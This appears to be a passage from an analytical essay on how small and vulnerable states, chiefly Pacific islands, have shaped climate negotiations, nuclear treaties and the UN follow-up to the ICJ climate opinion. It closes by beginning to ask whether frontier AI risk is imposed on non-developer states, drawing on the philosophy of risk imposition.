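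Unity seems to have mattered too, though it has weakened. Betzold and colleagues sorted the written submissions that AOSIS and its members made between 1995 and 2011, and counted who spoke in open sessions between 2007 and 2009. Until 2005, most submissions came from the group as a whole. From 2006, most members made at least one of their own, often because their interests differed. Papua New Guinea, for example, wanted payment for preserving its forests, while Singapore worried about rules on shipping fuel. The researchers still judged the alliance cohesive but acknowledged that public records show little of what happens in closed meetings.

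These studies mainly cover states that are both weak and highly exposed, so it is hard to separate the effect of a moral claim from that of numbers, skill or luck.

The simplest rival explanation is strength of numbers, since the alliance makes up about a fifth of the parties to the convention and belongs to the much larger G77. But the G77 also contains oil exporters, and Kasa, Gullberg and Heggelund (2008), in *The Group of 77 in the International Climate Negotiations*, described how these countries worked to slow the talks, to the disadvantage of the islands and the poorest states in the bloc. The size of the G77 therefore cannot explain the 1.5°C goal, which its oil exporters had strong reason to resist. It explains the fund much better, because oil exporters lose nothing when islands ask rich countries for money. Palmuu reports that in July 2026 Saudi Arabia was among the governments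 that pressed developed countries on their duty to pay.

Rich countries' self-interest explains a good deal more. They accepted a temperature goal that let each government choose its own target, and a fund to which they could give as little as they liked. They refused a compulsory levy and legal liability, both of which could have cost them a great deal. This pattern suggests that moral pressure works when it demands little of the states that give in. Self-interest does not explain why the Paris Agreement mentions 1.5°C, because the large emitters had already chosen 2°C and would have been content to keep it. The mention of 1.5°C is the best evidence that the islands had influence of their own.

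Genovese's explanation in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations* (2020) fits both the successes and the failures. She argues that weak states gain power when people in strong countries debate global justice and their leaders find it worthwhile to recognise a vulnerable state's moral authority, and that caring more about the climate or coordinating better is not enough. If she is right, strong governments can withdraw this influence when their voters' priorities change. The slow payments to the loss and damage fund suggest that some are doing so.

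### The cost of being seen as victims

Influence that depends on vulnerability can be demeaning. The geographer Carol Farbotko has argued that Western observers treat Tuvalu as a kind of laboratory, where the loss of the islands would prove that climate change is real. Such accounts present islanders as victims and credit other people with the science and the solutions. Carter and Howard (2020) found that much academic work similarly describes Pacific women as vulnerable beneficiaries of climate policy and overlooks those who negotiate it. A government that regards an island as doomed may also prefer to plan for its evacuation rather than cut emissions.

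Many islanders reject the image. In 2014 activists from across the Pacific used canoes to obstruct ships at an Australian coal port under the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting." Theys's *Leading the Way* describes Pacific countries as taking on a leadership role. Its cases include COP23 in 2017, where Fiji became the first small island state to preside over a climate conference. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, has presented the court campaigns as an effort by Pacific states to shape how others interpret the law.

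The record supports them, because islanders were not passive victims when they drafted the insurance scheme and assembled the coalition in Paris. But if Genovese is right about where their authority comes from, they cannot drop the language of vulnerability. They would have to describe the danger vividly enough to move foreign voters without suggesting that their countries are already lost.

### Overshoot and the collapse in Antalya

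Defending the 1.5°C limit became harder in 2026, when a UNEP report confirmed at the start of September that warming will exceed it. The next day, Pacific leaders meeting in Palau accepted this in the Belau Declaration but called on the world to keep 1.5°C "within reach". The two positions are compatible because temperatures could exceed the limit and later fall below it if countries remove carbon dioxide from the air. For an atoll, however, a temporary overshoot may do permanent damage. Newton Cain and Armbruster (2026) observed in *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* that the declaration restated the Pacific position more strongly but offered no way to return the issue to the centre of world politics.

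Australia had hoped to host COP31 with the Pacific islands, but the conference went to Turkey. The islands instead hosted a preparatory summit in Fiji and Tuvalu in October, meant to show world leaders the effects of climate change first-hand. More than 3,000 delegates took part, according to Green Climate Fund's *GCF-supported Tuvalu land restoration project takes centre stage as Pacific pre-COP opens* (2026). Fiji's foreign minister had named only five leaders from outside the Pacific who would attend, from Antigua and Barbuda, Cabo Verde, the Maldives, Thailand and Timor-Leste. National leaders usually skip such meetings, so the short list was less of a humiliation than some newspapers described. But four of the five led small island states and needed little persuading.

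COP31 ended in Antalya on 22 November without agreement on its main political text. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) mainly blame the European Union, which had threatened to walk out, and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its flaws. The text offered the vulnerable countries that rejected it little, so they lost little by refusing, but they also gained nothing on fossil fuels.

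The loss and damage fund did no better. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) describes how developing countries asked the conference to call on rich countries for substantial new contributions. The final decision did not even mention the importance of adequate and predictable resources. New Zealand argued that it was premature to give the fund more guidance before it had approved its first funding requests. Governments had agreed to create the fund four years earlier.

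More happened outside the formal talks, where a growing number of countries backed plans to move away from fossil fuels and around 80 signed up to a global electrification target. Such groups can act without waiting for the most reluctant government, although they cannot bind it. Regenvanu had already complained of the climate talks' "compromised consensus decision making" in Islands Business' *Changing legal obligations on climate action* (2025). Vanuatu took its next resolution to the General Assembly, where it could win a vote. Opponents of nuclear weapons had gone further in 2017, when they negotiated a treaty without any nuclear-armed states.

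## Writing a treaty without the nuclear-armed states

Pacific governments have twice helped write nuclear treaties without waiting for the nuclear-armed states to agree, first for their own region in 1985 and then for the whole world in 2017.

### The South Pacific zone

In 1985 France was still testing nuclear weapons underground in the South Pacific. The International Court of Justice's 1974 judgment had left it free to do so. Members of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, responded with a treaty creating a nuclear-free zone. They opened it for signature at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and it took effect in December 1986. According to the United Nations' *Treaty of Rarotonga*, the zone runs from the west coast of Australia to the edge of the Latin American nuclear-free zone, and from the equator to 60 degrees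 south. The 13 parties may not make or acquire nuclear explosives, and they must prevent others from stationing or testing them on their territory. They also promise not to dump radioactive waste in the zone's waters.

The treaty lets each party decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit. This leaves a large gap, because a submarine carrying nuclear missiles can call at a port where nobody may station the same missiles. Australia had wanted to leave that choice to each party. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Time for the United States to Ratify the SPNFZ Protocols* quotes an April 1985 cabinet paper in which the foreign minister explained that the proposal would preserve the advantages of the American alliance. Vanuatu thought the treaty too weak and did not join until the mid-1990s.

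The nuclear powers can accept limits of their own by joining three protocols. The first applies the treaty's bans to any territories they hold in the zone, the second forbids them to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the parties, and the third forbids testing anywhere in the zone. The Soviet Union and China, which had no territories there, accepted the second and third in the 1980s. France, Britain and the United States signed all three in March 1996, two months after France's last test. France ratified them that year and Britain the next. President Obama asked the US Senate to approve the protocols in 2011, but it has not done so.

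France had already stopped testing when it signed, so the treaty deserves little credit for ending the tests, but it did make them harder to resume. The third protocol covers underground explosions as well as atmospheric ones, which closed the gap that had cost New Zealand its court case in 1995. The parties have given the treaty little attention since then. PINA's *The spirit of the Rarotonga Treaty* (2026) notes that the meeting they called for December 2026 was only their second in 40 years.

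The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau stayed out of the Rarotonga Treaty for decades. All three lie north of the equator, outside the original zone, and have Compacts that give the United States military rights. Johnson's *RMI signs Rarotonga Treaty* reports that the Marshall Islands signed on 3 March 2025, after consulting Washington. American officials raised no objection, but the two governments agreed to negotiate a memorandum on US defence obligations before the Marshallese parliament considers ratification. The country becomes a party only when it ratifies, and the UN still lists 13 parties.

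### From three conferences to the General Assembly

The consensus rule that hindered the climate talks also hindered global disarmament talks. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states, has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Norway, Mexico and Austria bypassed it in 2013 and 2014 by hosting three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons.

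This choice of subject helped weak states. Nuclear-armed governments have most of the expertise on deterrence and nearly all of the secrets, but doctors and survivors can speak with as much authority as any general about burns, radiation sickness and the collapse of hospitals. The first conference, in Oslo, concluded that no state or relief agency could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. At the end of the Vienna meeting, Austria pledged to work towards filling what it called a legal gap, since treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones.

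Supporters then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against negotiations, warning that a ban could disrupt nuclear planning and the movement of American forces through allied territory. The Assembly approved the talks that December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states and almost every country under American nuclear protection stayed away from the negotiations.

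### How Costa Rica ran the talks

Elayne Whyte, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided over the negotiations in New York between March and July 2017. In *The Power of the Powerless*, Whyte (2023) describes a coalition led by Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa that worked closely with campaigners and survivors. More than 130 delegations and over 200 representatives of outside groups took part, and specialists contributed more than 50 working papers.

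In Whyte's account, the main novelty was that the talks began without a draft. Diplomats who receive a text at the start tend to defend fixed positions and put brackets around the words they dispute, and the brackets can multiply until nobody can agree on anything. Whyte first asked delegations what they wanted the treaty to achieve, then wrote a draft around the points on which they already agreed. Scientists and survivors spoke during the sessions themselves, which is rare in nuclear diplomacy. The negotiation took less than four weeks of meetings.

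On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to host another country's, or to help anyone do any of these things. It came into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

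The United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They argued that a ban that ignored the reasons for nuclear deterrence could not eliminate a single weapon and would only divide countries further.

Whyte, who ran the negotiations, credits their success largely to good methods. The absence of the main opponents probably helped at least as much. Building a text around points of agreement is much easier when no nuclear-armed state is taking part. The negotiators also postponed one of the hardest questions, who would check that a nuclear-armed state had really dismantled its arsenal. The treaty requires the parties to designate a "competent international authority" to do this, and they had not done so by the end of their second meeting in 2023. A nuclear-armed government would have insisted on settling that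 question before signing, and might have used it to delay the treaty for years. Because these governments boycotted the talks, the supporters got a clear prohibition quickly, but they could not test it against the objections of the states that would have to disarm.

### Victim assistance and clean-up

In 2016, before negotiations began, the Pacific states of Fiji, Nauru, Palau, Samoa and Tuvalu gave a UN working group a list of elements for a ban treaty, including the rights of victims. Survivors of nuclear tests in Australia and the Marshall Islands later spoke at the negotiations. The treaty's preamble acknowledges the suffering of people affected by nuclear testing and of survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. It also recognizes the disproportionate effect of nuclear weapons activities on indigenous peoples.

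The text on clean-up became stronger during the talks. Whyte's first draft, from May 2017, gave a contaminated state only a right to ask for help. Article 6 of the final treaty requires each party to take "necessary and appropriate measures" to clean up contaminated areas under its control. Each party must also provide affected people in its jurisdiction with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support. Article 7 requires parties to help if they are able, and assigns a particular responsibility to any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons. Pacific delegations can claim some credit for the stronger text, though other governments and humanitarian groups wanted it too, and nobody can measure how much each contributed.

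Under these rules, the burden of helping victims falls, strangely, on the countries where the weapons were tested. Kiribati and Kazakhstan have joined the treaty, so they must look after the people harmed by British and American tests in what is now Kiribati and by Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. The states that tested there have not joined, so they have no duties under it. The drafters had a practical reason for this, since only the government of a place can run its clinics or fence off its soil. Article 6 also says that other states' existing obligations remain. Still, an islander could fairly complain that the treaty makes Kiribati responsible for dealing with harm that Britain and the United States caused.

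Kiribati and Kazakhstan tried to correct this by leading the parties' work on a trust fund. The parties disagreed over who could pay into it. Some feared that a nuclear-armed state could donate instead of joining the treaty or accepting responsibility. Others replied that victims need care whoever pays for it, and that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions accept money from non-members, including the United States. The case for accepting the money is more convincing, because a fund without contributions from nuclear-armed states would depend mainly on countries that never tested nuclear weapons.

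The parties had hoped to establish the fund in March 2025. At their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, they agreed on an international mechanism to help victims but deferred the fund again, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Large donations look unlikely. In October 2026 the United States, France, Britain, Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for help to survivors of nuclear testing, PINA reports. Four of those five states together conducted the great majority of the world's nuclear tests.

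### Why the Marshall Islands stayed outside

The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014, voted for the treaty in 2017 and attended the parties' first meeting as an observer in 2022, but it has not joined. Comparing the treaty with the Rarotonga agreement helps explain this decision.

| | Rarotonga (1985) | Nuclear ban treaty (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear weapons | Banned | Banned |
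| Visits by foreign ships and aircraft | Each party decides | Not mentioned |
| Helping others | No help with making or acquiring nuclear weapons | No help with any banned activity, including possession |
| Victims of past tests | Not covered | The state where they live must assist them |

The United States tests missiles at Kwajalein atoll under the Compact, including types built to carry nuclear warheads. A Marshallese government that joined the ban would have to explain why hosting those tests did not count as helping another state possess nuclear weapons. It could argue that a missile without a warhead is not a nuclear weapon, but the United States would not welcome that debate. Even the milder Rarotonga treaty raises the same problem. In RNZ's *Concern US presence could run against Marshalls nuclear-free treaty* (2025), Johnson said people could "fairly easily" see the country's defence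 arrangements as conflicting with it.

The Compact does not fully explain why the Marshall Islands has not joined the ban, because Palau has one too and joined in 2018. But Palau has no equivalent of Kwajalein, and the United States did not test nuclear weapons there. Article 6 would also require the Marshall Islands to clean up its atolls and care for the people injured by American tests. The clause preserving other states' obligations is of limited help because the United States considers that the 1986 settlement ended its own.

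Defence ties therefore seem to limit what a dependent state will sign more than what it will say. The Marshallese government can accuse Washington at the UN, and was still demanding justice there in September 2026, according to ICAN's *At the UN* (2026). It could even sue Washington, because American judges were free to dismiss the case and the missile tests could continue in the meantime. Joining the ban would be a more direct challenge, because it would put the Marshall Islands itself under a duty that might clash with the military access it gives in exchange for money and protection.

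Other Pacific countries have fewer such constraints. Eleven members of the Forum have signed the ban, including Tonga, which signed in July 2026 (Matangi Tonga, *Tonga signs three key UN treaties on nuclear disarmament and ocean conservation*, 2026). The region's most exposed country has not joined the treaty, although its history helped to justify it.

### What the ban has changed

By late November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, a slight majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None has nuclear weapons. Nearly all had already promised, when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to acquire any, so the ban's main legal effect is to forbid hosting and assistance and create the duties towards victims.

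Supporters of the ban never expected nuclear-armed states to sign it immediately. They hoped it would make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties had done for landmines and cluster munitions, and that banks, voters and allied governments would then put pressure on the nuclear-armed states.

Some investors have divested from companies that make nuclear weapons. ABP, the Dutch public employees' pension fund and one of the largest in the world, announced in 2018 that it would do so, citing changes in society, including internationally. The timing fits the supporters' theory, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund had begun excluding such companies more than a decade before the treaty. Divestment also has a limited effect in this industry because the customers are governments, which will pay whatever a warhead costs, and because another fund can buy the shares that one sells.

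The treaty has started arguments in allied countries without changing their policies. Australia's Labor Party promised in 2018 to join the ban once in government, subject to conditions on verification and wider support. It took office in 2022 and has not signed, although the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house attended the review conference as an observer. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, declined to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the campaigner Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate in Japan about loosening its long-standing non-nuclear principles to allow American nuclear weapons into the country. Allied governments that feel threatened by Russia, China or North Korea have mostly moved closer to American nuclear protection.

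The ban has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that he expected the total to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. In a declaration quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the parties rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals. The governments modernising their arsenals were not there to vote on the declaration.

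Whyte would answer that it is too soon to judge. She recalls that in 1958 Ireland, then a country of 2.8 million people, proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States considered the idea "dangerous and disruptive", but by 1961 it supported a revised version, and the two superpowers later built the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same concept. This is a good example of a small state's proposal becoming law that large states accept. But the Irish resolution was changed to meet NATO's concerns, and both superpowers had an interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the ban would require them to give up their own.

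The landmine treaty is a closer comparison, and it supports both sides. The United States never joined, yet for years it largely stopped using the mines, which suggests that a ban can influence a state that rejects it. But as security in Europe worsened, the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. If fear can undo a norm against a weapon of modest military value, a norm against nuclear weapons, which governments regard as their ultimate protection, will need much longer to take hold.

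Still, nuclear-armed governments have not treated the ban as irrelevant. The United States lobbied its allies against the treaty in 2016, which suggests it thought the treaty could harm its plans even if no nuclear power joined. The ban makes it awkward for a country to host American weapons or help prepare for their use, which could matter if a future government in an allied state wanted to stop. So far, it has mainly strengthened commitments among states that posed no nuclear danger. Supporters can reasonably defend it as a slow way to change what governments consider acceptable, but it has not yet made people exposed to the weapons any safer.

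## Turning an opinion into action under pressure from larger states

The International Court of Justice cannot enforce an advisory opinion, so the effect of its July 2025 climate opinion depended mostly on what others did next. Governments had to accept the Court's account of their duties, because states can easily ignore an interpretation that many others openly reject. Someone had to set up a process for following up on the opinion, and courts that can issue binding orders had to start using it in their own cases.

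Vanuatu began with the General Assembly, which had requested the opinion and where opponents of a follow-up have no veto. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, argued that opponents could stop a follow-up in other forums, such as the climate summits, according to Global Government Forum's *Draft UN resolution seeks to turn International Court of Justice decision*.

### What Vanuatu gave up

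In early February 2026 Vanuatu sent a first draft of the resolution to all UN members. It had written the draft with a core group of 12 other states, including Barbados, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore (PINA, *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation*, 2026). Eleven rounds of consultations followed. According to PINA, Vanuatu's envoy, Lee-Anne Sackett, said the only aim beyond compromise was for the Assembly to welcome the opinion fully and unequivocally.

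Almost everything else was negotiable. The table compares the first draft with the final resolution on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion. The first draft's wording comes from Climate Home News (2026), which saw the draft, and from the climate news outlet Drilled.

| Subject | First draft, February 2026 | Adopted text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion | Full welcome | Full welcome, as an "authoritative contribution" to clarifying existing law |
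| Compensation | "Full and prompt reparation" for climate damage | A reminder that a breach may lead to full reparation if the claimant can show a sufficiently direct causal link |
| Unlawful conduct | A demand that states stop wrongful acts that add to emissions | A call to respect existing obligations, and a reminder that a breach may bring a duty to stop |
| Damage register | An international register of climate damage | No register |
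| Fossil fuels | A "rapid, just and quantified" phase-out of production and use | A transition away from fossil fuels "in energy systems", and an end to some inefficient subsidies |

The change on compensation did not alter anyone's legal rights, because the Court's findings still stand. But the adopted text only repeats those findings, with all their conditions, and leaves out the mechanism for paying reparations that Vanuatu had also wanted.

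The register was probably the greatest practical loss. It would have collected evidence of "damage, loss or injury attributable to climate change", according to PINA's *Vanuatu pursues climate justice at UN despite backlash* (2026). The proposal had a modest precedent. After the Court's 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel built in occupied Palestinian territory, the Assembly created a similar register, which records claims without paying them. But large emitters could see that listing losses is a step towards demanding payment. In March the drafters replaced the register with a request for a report on the idea, and the final text does not mention the register.

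The Assembly instead asked the UN Secretary-General for a report on "ways to advance compliance". The report is due in the session that opens in September 2027, and the subject is on the provisional agenda for the session after that. The report may discuss gaps in international efforts, but it must not imply that any state is responsible for a breach. Vishal Prasad, who directs the students' organisation that began the campaign, expects the report to assess compliance, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) argues that the mandate rules this out. The wording better supports the second view, although a determined Secretary-General could list the missing register among the gaps.

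On fossil fuels, the Assembly's resolution is weaker than both the Court's opinion and the first draft. The judges said that licensing exploration or subsidising production might be unlawful, but the resolution does not mention licences or production. Its phrase about a transition comes from the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, and Sackett called accepting that phrase a "major concession".

The islands did better on rising seas. The Court had found only that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost its territory. The Assembly went further and affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise", over objections from Canada and Japan. It also affirmed that keeping existing maritime charts provides legal certainty. Neither point obliges a large emitter to cut emissions or pay anyone.

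### American pressure and four amendments

The United States wanted no resolution at all. Briefly's *Vanuatu moves forward with UN climate resolution despite Trump opposition* quotes guidance to US embassies and consulates in which the Trump administration called the text a potential "major threat to US industry". In Mathieson (2026), *Vanuatu takes stand on UN climate change resolution*, Regenvanu said the United States had asked Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution and had "pushed back on the language". Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Vanuatu's lead lawyer in the climate case, told Drilled that a group of opponents was also lobbying governments that had earlier supported the campaign. Vanuatu had hoped for a vote by the end of 2025, and then on 22 April 2026, but the vote took place on 20 May.

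In that day's debate, recorded in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), the American delegate acknowledged that the sponsors had moderated the text but still opposed it. She said the Court was wrong to find a duty to prevent harm to the global climate, and that such a duty would interfere with each country's control of its own energy policy. Vanuatu's concessions therefore did not win American support, and they made more sense as an attempt to keep the support of hesitant governments.

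Opponents also tried to change the text from the floor. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Algeria and several allies, most of them oil producers, proposed four amendments. Vanuatu asked the Assembly to vote on all four together, which would have forced any state that wanted stronger language on climate finance to vote for weakening the Court's findings too. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected that the rules require a vote on each amendment, and withdrew theirs. The Assembly agreed by 92 votes to 56 to combine the other two. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait then reintroduced their amendments orally, and the Assembly rejected all four.

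| Amendment | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Paris Agreement terms, including on finance, and change the paragraph on energy | 53 | 91 | 20 |
| Delete the future agenda item | 33 | 100 | 23 |
| Ask states to consider the Court's views "as appropriate", instead of complying with the duties it identified | 34 | 97 | 26 |

The short Saudi change, "as appropriate", would have done the most damage because it would have let each government decide which of the Court's findings to accept. Mexico objected to it for much the same reason.

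The finance amendment was harder to dismiss. The Court had found that rich countries must help poorer ones pay for climate action, but the resolution left this out. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose members need that money, voted against the amendment because it would reopen the compromise and because it omitted Paris Agreement provisions that protect small islands. Vanuatu's tactic kept the text intact but gave reluctant governments a fair complaint about procedure. Pakistan warned that others could use the same tactic to suppress amendments in future.

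### What 141 votes were worth

The International Court of Justice resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The UN's roll call lists another 16 members that did not vote, including Kiribati and Dominica, which had both sponsored the text. Supporters made up 94.6% of members voting yes or no, 79.7% if abstentions are included, and 73.1% of all 193 members. Passage was never in much doubt, since even under the two-thirds rule 16 yes votes would have been enough against eight no votes. Vanuatu needed broad support, and Sackett had cited earlier resolutions with 130 to 150 supporters as a guide.

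Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted no. India abstained, so of the four countries that emit the most, only China voted in favour.

Half of the 28 abstaining states were African, and money was a common complaint. Nigeria said that the text pressed poor countries to give up fossil fuels without matching promises of finance and technology. Namibia, Algeria and Pakistan made similar points. India noted that the term "climate finance" did not appear in the text, and feared that courts would start judging countries' national climate plans. India told the islands that sympathy for them had kept it from voting no. Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar abstained after sponsoring amendments.

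Other governments objected to the forum. Türkiye, which was about to host the COP31 climate summit, said on 4 June that climate questions belonged in the consensus-based talks, according to UN Transcripts. It also rejected references to the law of the sea convention, which it has not joined. Paraguay feared that the resolution would upset the balance of the Paris Agreement.

A paragraph on finance might have won some of these votes but lost others in Europe. Vanuatu had to satisfy rich countries that feared liability and poor ones that wanted help paying for the transition, and it couldn't fully please either.

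Many of the 141 also attached reservations. Australia said its vote did not mean it agreed with every part of the opinion. The United Kingdom still doubted that customary law protects the climate. Timor-Leste, a small island state that plans to keep using its natural resources, said its vote did not show that it believed the text reflected customary law. These statements matter because a customary rule depends partly on states believing that the law requires what they do. Bryce Rudyk, a legal adviser to the island alliance, told Drilled that the process was about states agreeing with the Court's conclusions so that these become the accepted understanding of the law. By that test, Vanuatu achieved less than the 73% figure suggests.

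Support had also fallen since 2023, when the Assembly requested the opinion without a vote and 132 members sponsored the request. Vanuatu counted 90 sponsors in 2026. Some decline was likely, because a government commits to much less by asking a court what the law is than by accepting the answer.

### How larger states punish or tempt small ones

There is no publicly documented case of the United States cutting aid, refusing visas or raising tariffs to punish Vanuatu for the resolution. Vanuatu was a difficult target because its three largest funders, Australia, China and New Zealand, all voted in favour. More surprisingly, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Micronesia joined the core group, although all three depend on American money under their Compacts. In 2011 American opposition had helped stop Palau's first attempt to get a climate opinion. By 2026 defiance was probably safer, because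 Washington had already committed the Compact money for 20 years and so many other states were taking the same position.

Larger states have used their leverage in other disputes. In June 2025 New Zealand paused NZ$18.2 million in funding for the Cook Islands, a self-governing Pacific country, over agreements it had made with China without properly consulting New Zealand. In 2017 China stopped package tours to Palau, which recognises Taiwan. This was effectively a trade sanction, because about half of Palau's tourists had been Chinese. The United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand in 1986, after New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

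A large state may be able to delay a measure just by threatening its supporters. In October 2025, governments were about to vote at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, on charging ships for their emissions. The United States warned supporters that it was considering visa restrictions, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Some had their own reasons for delay, but the vote was close enough that the threats may have changed the result.

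Rewards are harder to trace, because both sides can present them as ordinary aid. China's spending on roads and aircraft in Kiribati after Kiribati stopped recognizing Taiwan is a fairly open example. Private threats also leave few records, so larger states probably use such pressure more often than the documented cases show.

### The opinion in other courts

Regenvanu expects the opinion to have its greatest effect in national courts, where citizens can sue their own governments. These cases can proceed without a state's consent to an international lawsuit, and the courts' orders are binding.

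The best example so far comes from Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. In early 2026 a Dutch court ruled for Greenpeace, finding that the state had discriminated against the islanders in its climate policy. The judges treated the ICJ's opinion as evidence of an international consensus that states must act in time, and ordered the government to help Bonaire adapt (Tabak, 2026, *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case*). Greenpeace also relied on an opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, so it might have won without the ICJ's. The Dutch government appealed, even though its diplomats were in Vanuatu's core group.

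Other results have been weaker. In August 2025 a Brazilian judge cited the opinion when ordering a coal plant and mine to stop operating, but an appeal court suspended the order because it thought she had intruded on policy-making. The European Court of Human Rights referred to the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil exploration but declined to require limits on emissions. South Korean farmers are citing it in suing KEPCO, a state-owned electricity company, for damages. The Council of Europe has used it when checking whether Switzerland is complying with an earlier climate judgment.

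Judges have mostly used the opinion to support duties they could also find in national or human rights law, so its separate effect is hard to measure. None of these cases has made a large emitter compensate another country.

### A poor reception at the climate summits

At COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, Monaco and Mexico proposed including the opinion in the negotiations. During talks on loss and damage, Saudi Arabia called this a "red line" and, observers told Tabak, suggested suspending the session if others insisted. The presidency's concluding decision omitted the opinion. At least 24 countries welcomed the opinion in a separate declaration on moving away from fossil fuels.

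Tabak blames poor coordination as well as hostility. The government lawyers who had argued in The Hague had not worked closely enough with their countries' climate negotiators, and funding cuts had weakened the organisations that might have connected them. Better preparation would have helped but could not have overcome the consensus rule.

Governments at COP31 in Antalya never agreed on a main political text in which they could have endorsed the opinion. The consensus-based talks broke down under the presidency of Türkiye, which had defended them when it abstained in May, six months earlier.

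### Has anything changed?

The opinion has not produced quick cuts in emissions or large payments, and Tabak concludes that climate action has gone backwards since it was issued. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and a group of UN experts found that governments at COP30 had failed to uphold the standards the Court had clarified. As of late September 2026, the loss and damage fund had paid nothing to developing countries, and existing policies would take warming far beyond 1.5°C.

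The reply is that courts rarely work so fast. Tabak herself regards the opinion as a long-term reference point for lawyers and governments. The Court's 1996 statement on protecting other states' environments, for example, became important only 29 years later, in the climate opinion. After the Court's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, the General Assembly voted 116 to 6 for Britain to leave the islands within six months. Britain refused, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand sovereignty to Mauritius while keeping a military base there. British ministers said they wanted to protect the base from further legal rulings.

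But the claim that legal effects are merely slow could excuse any failure, so it is credible only if signs of those effects appear along the way. Governments have still not concluded the nuclear disarmament talks that the Court required of them in 1996. The Chagos dispute involved one territory and one government that could give it up, whereas emissions come from every country and from the energy that most economies still depend on.

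- The Bonaire judgment survives on appeal, and the Dutch government spends money on the island that it had not already planned to spend.
- The Secretary-General's report proposes a register or another concrete mechanism, and the Assembly creates it in the session that opens in September 2028. Japan wants the report merely to compile governments' views, which would suggest that the process has stalled.
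- Governments or courts cancel fossil fuel licences or tighten national targets, give the opinion as a reason, and keep to the decision after appeals and elections. Speeches that praise the Court do not count.
- An exposed state finds a large emitter that has accepted a court's jurisdiction, wins a judgment and receives payment. If emitters start withdrawing their consent instead, as France and Britain did over nuclear weapons, they will have shown that they fear the opinion, but they will also have made it less useful.
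- The next round of national climate plans, due by 2030, is clearly more ambitious, and emissions fall faster in countries whose courts apply the opinion than in similar countries whose courts do not. Falling emissions everywhere could simply reflect cheaper solar power and batteries.

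## Testing whether AI risk is imposed on other states in the same way

The Marshall Islands and Vanuatu accused larger states of imposing a danger on them. A non-developer state (one that hosts no company or project building frontier AI) could make the same accusation only if it is true of AI. The worst harm AI might do has not happened and may never happen, so the accusation depends on whether exposing people to a risk of harm can wrong them even if the harm never occurs.

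### When a chance of harm is a wrong

Philosophers who believe in individual rights have struggled with this problem for half a century. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. If any probability is enough, ordinary life becomes impossible. Rights could instead protect people only against risks above a certain level, but nobody has found a credible way to derive that level, according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, and it seems wrong to set one without considering the risky activity's benefits.

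Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, also examines another repair, under which people may infringe the right but owe compensation if they do. He finds serious practical problems with both repairs, and thinks these problems seem fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain which level of risk matters morally. Regulators set limits without such an explanation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. This limit is a convention, but it allows a comparison.

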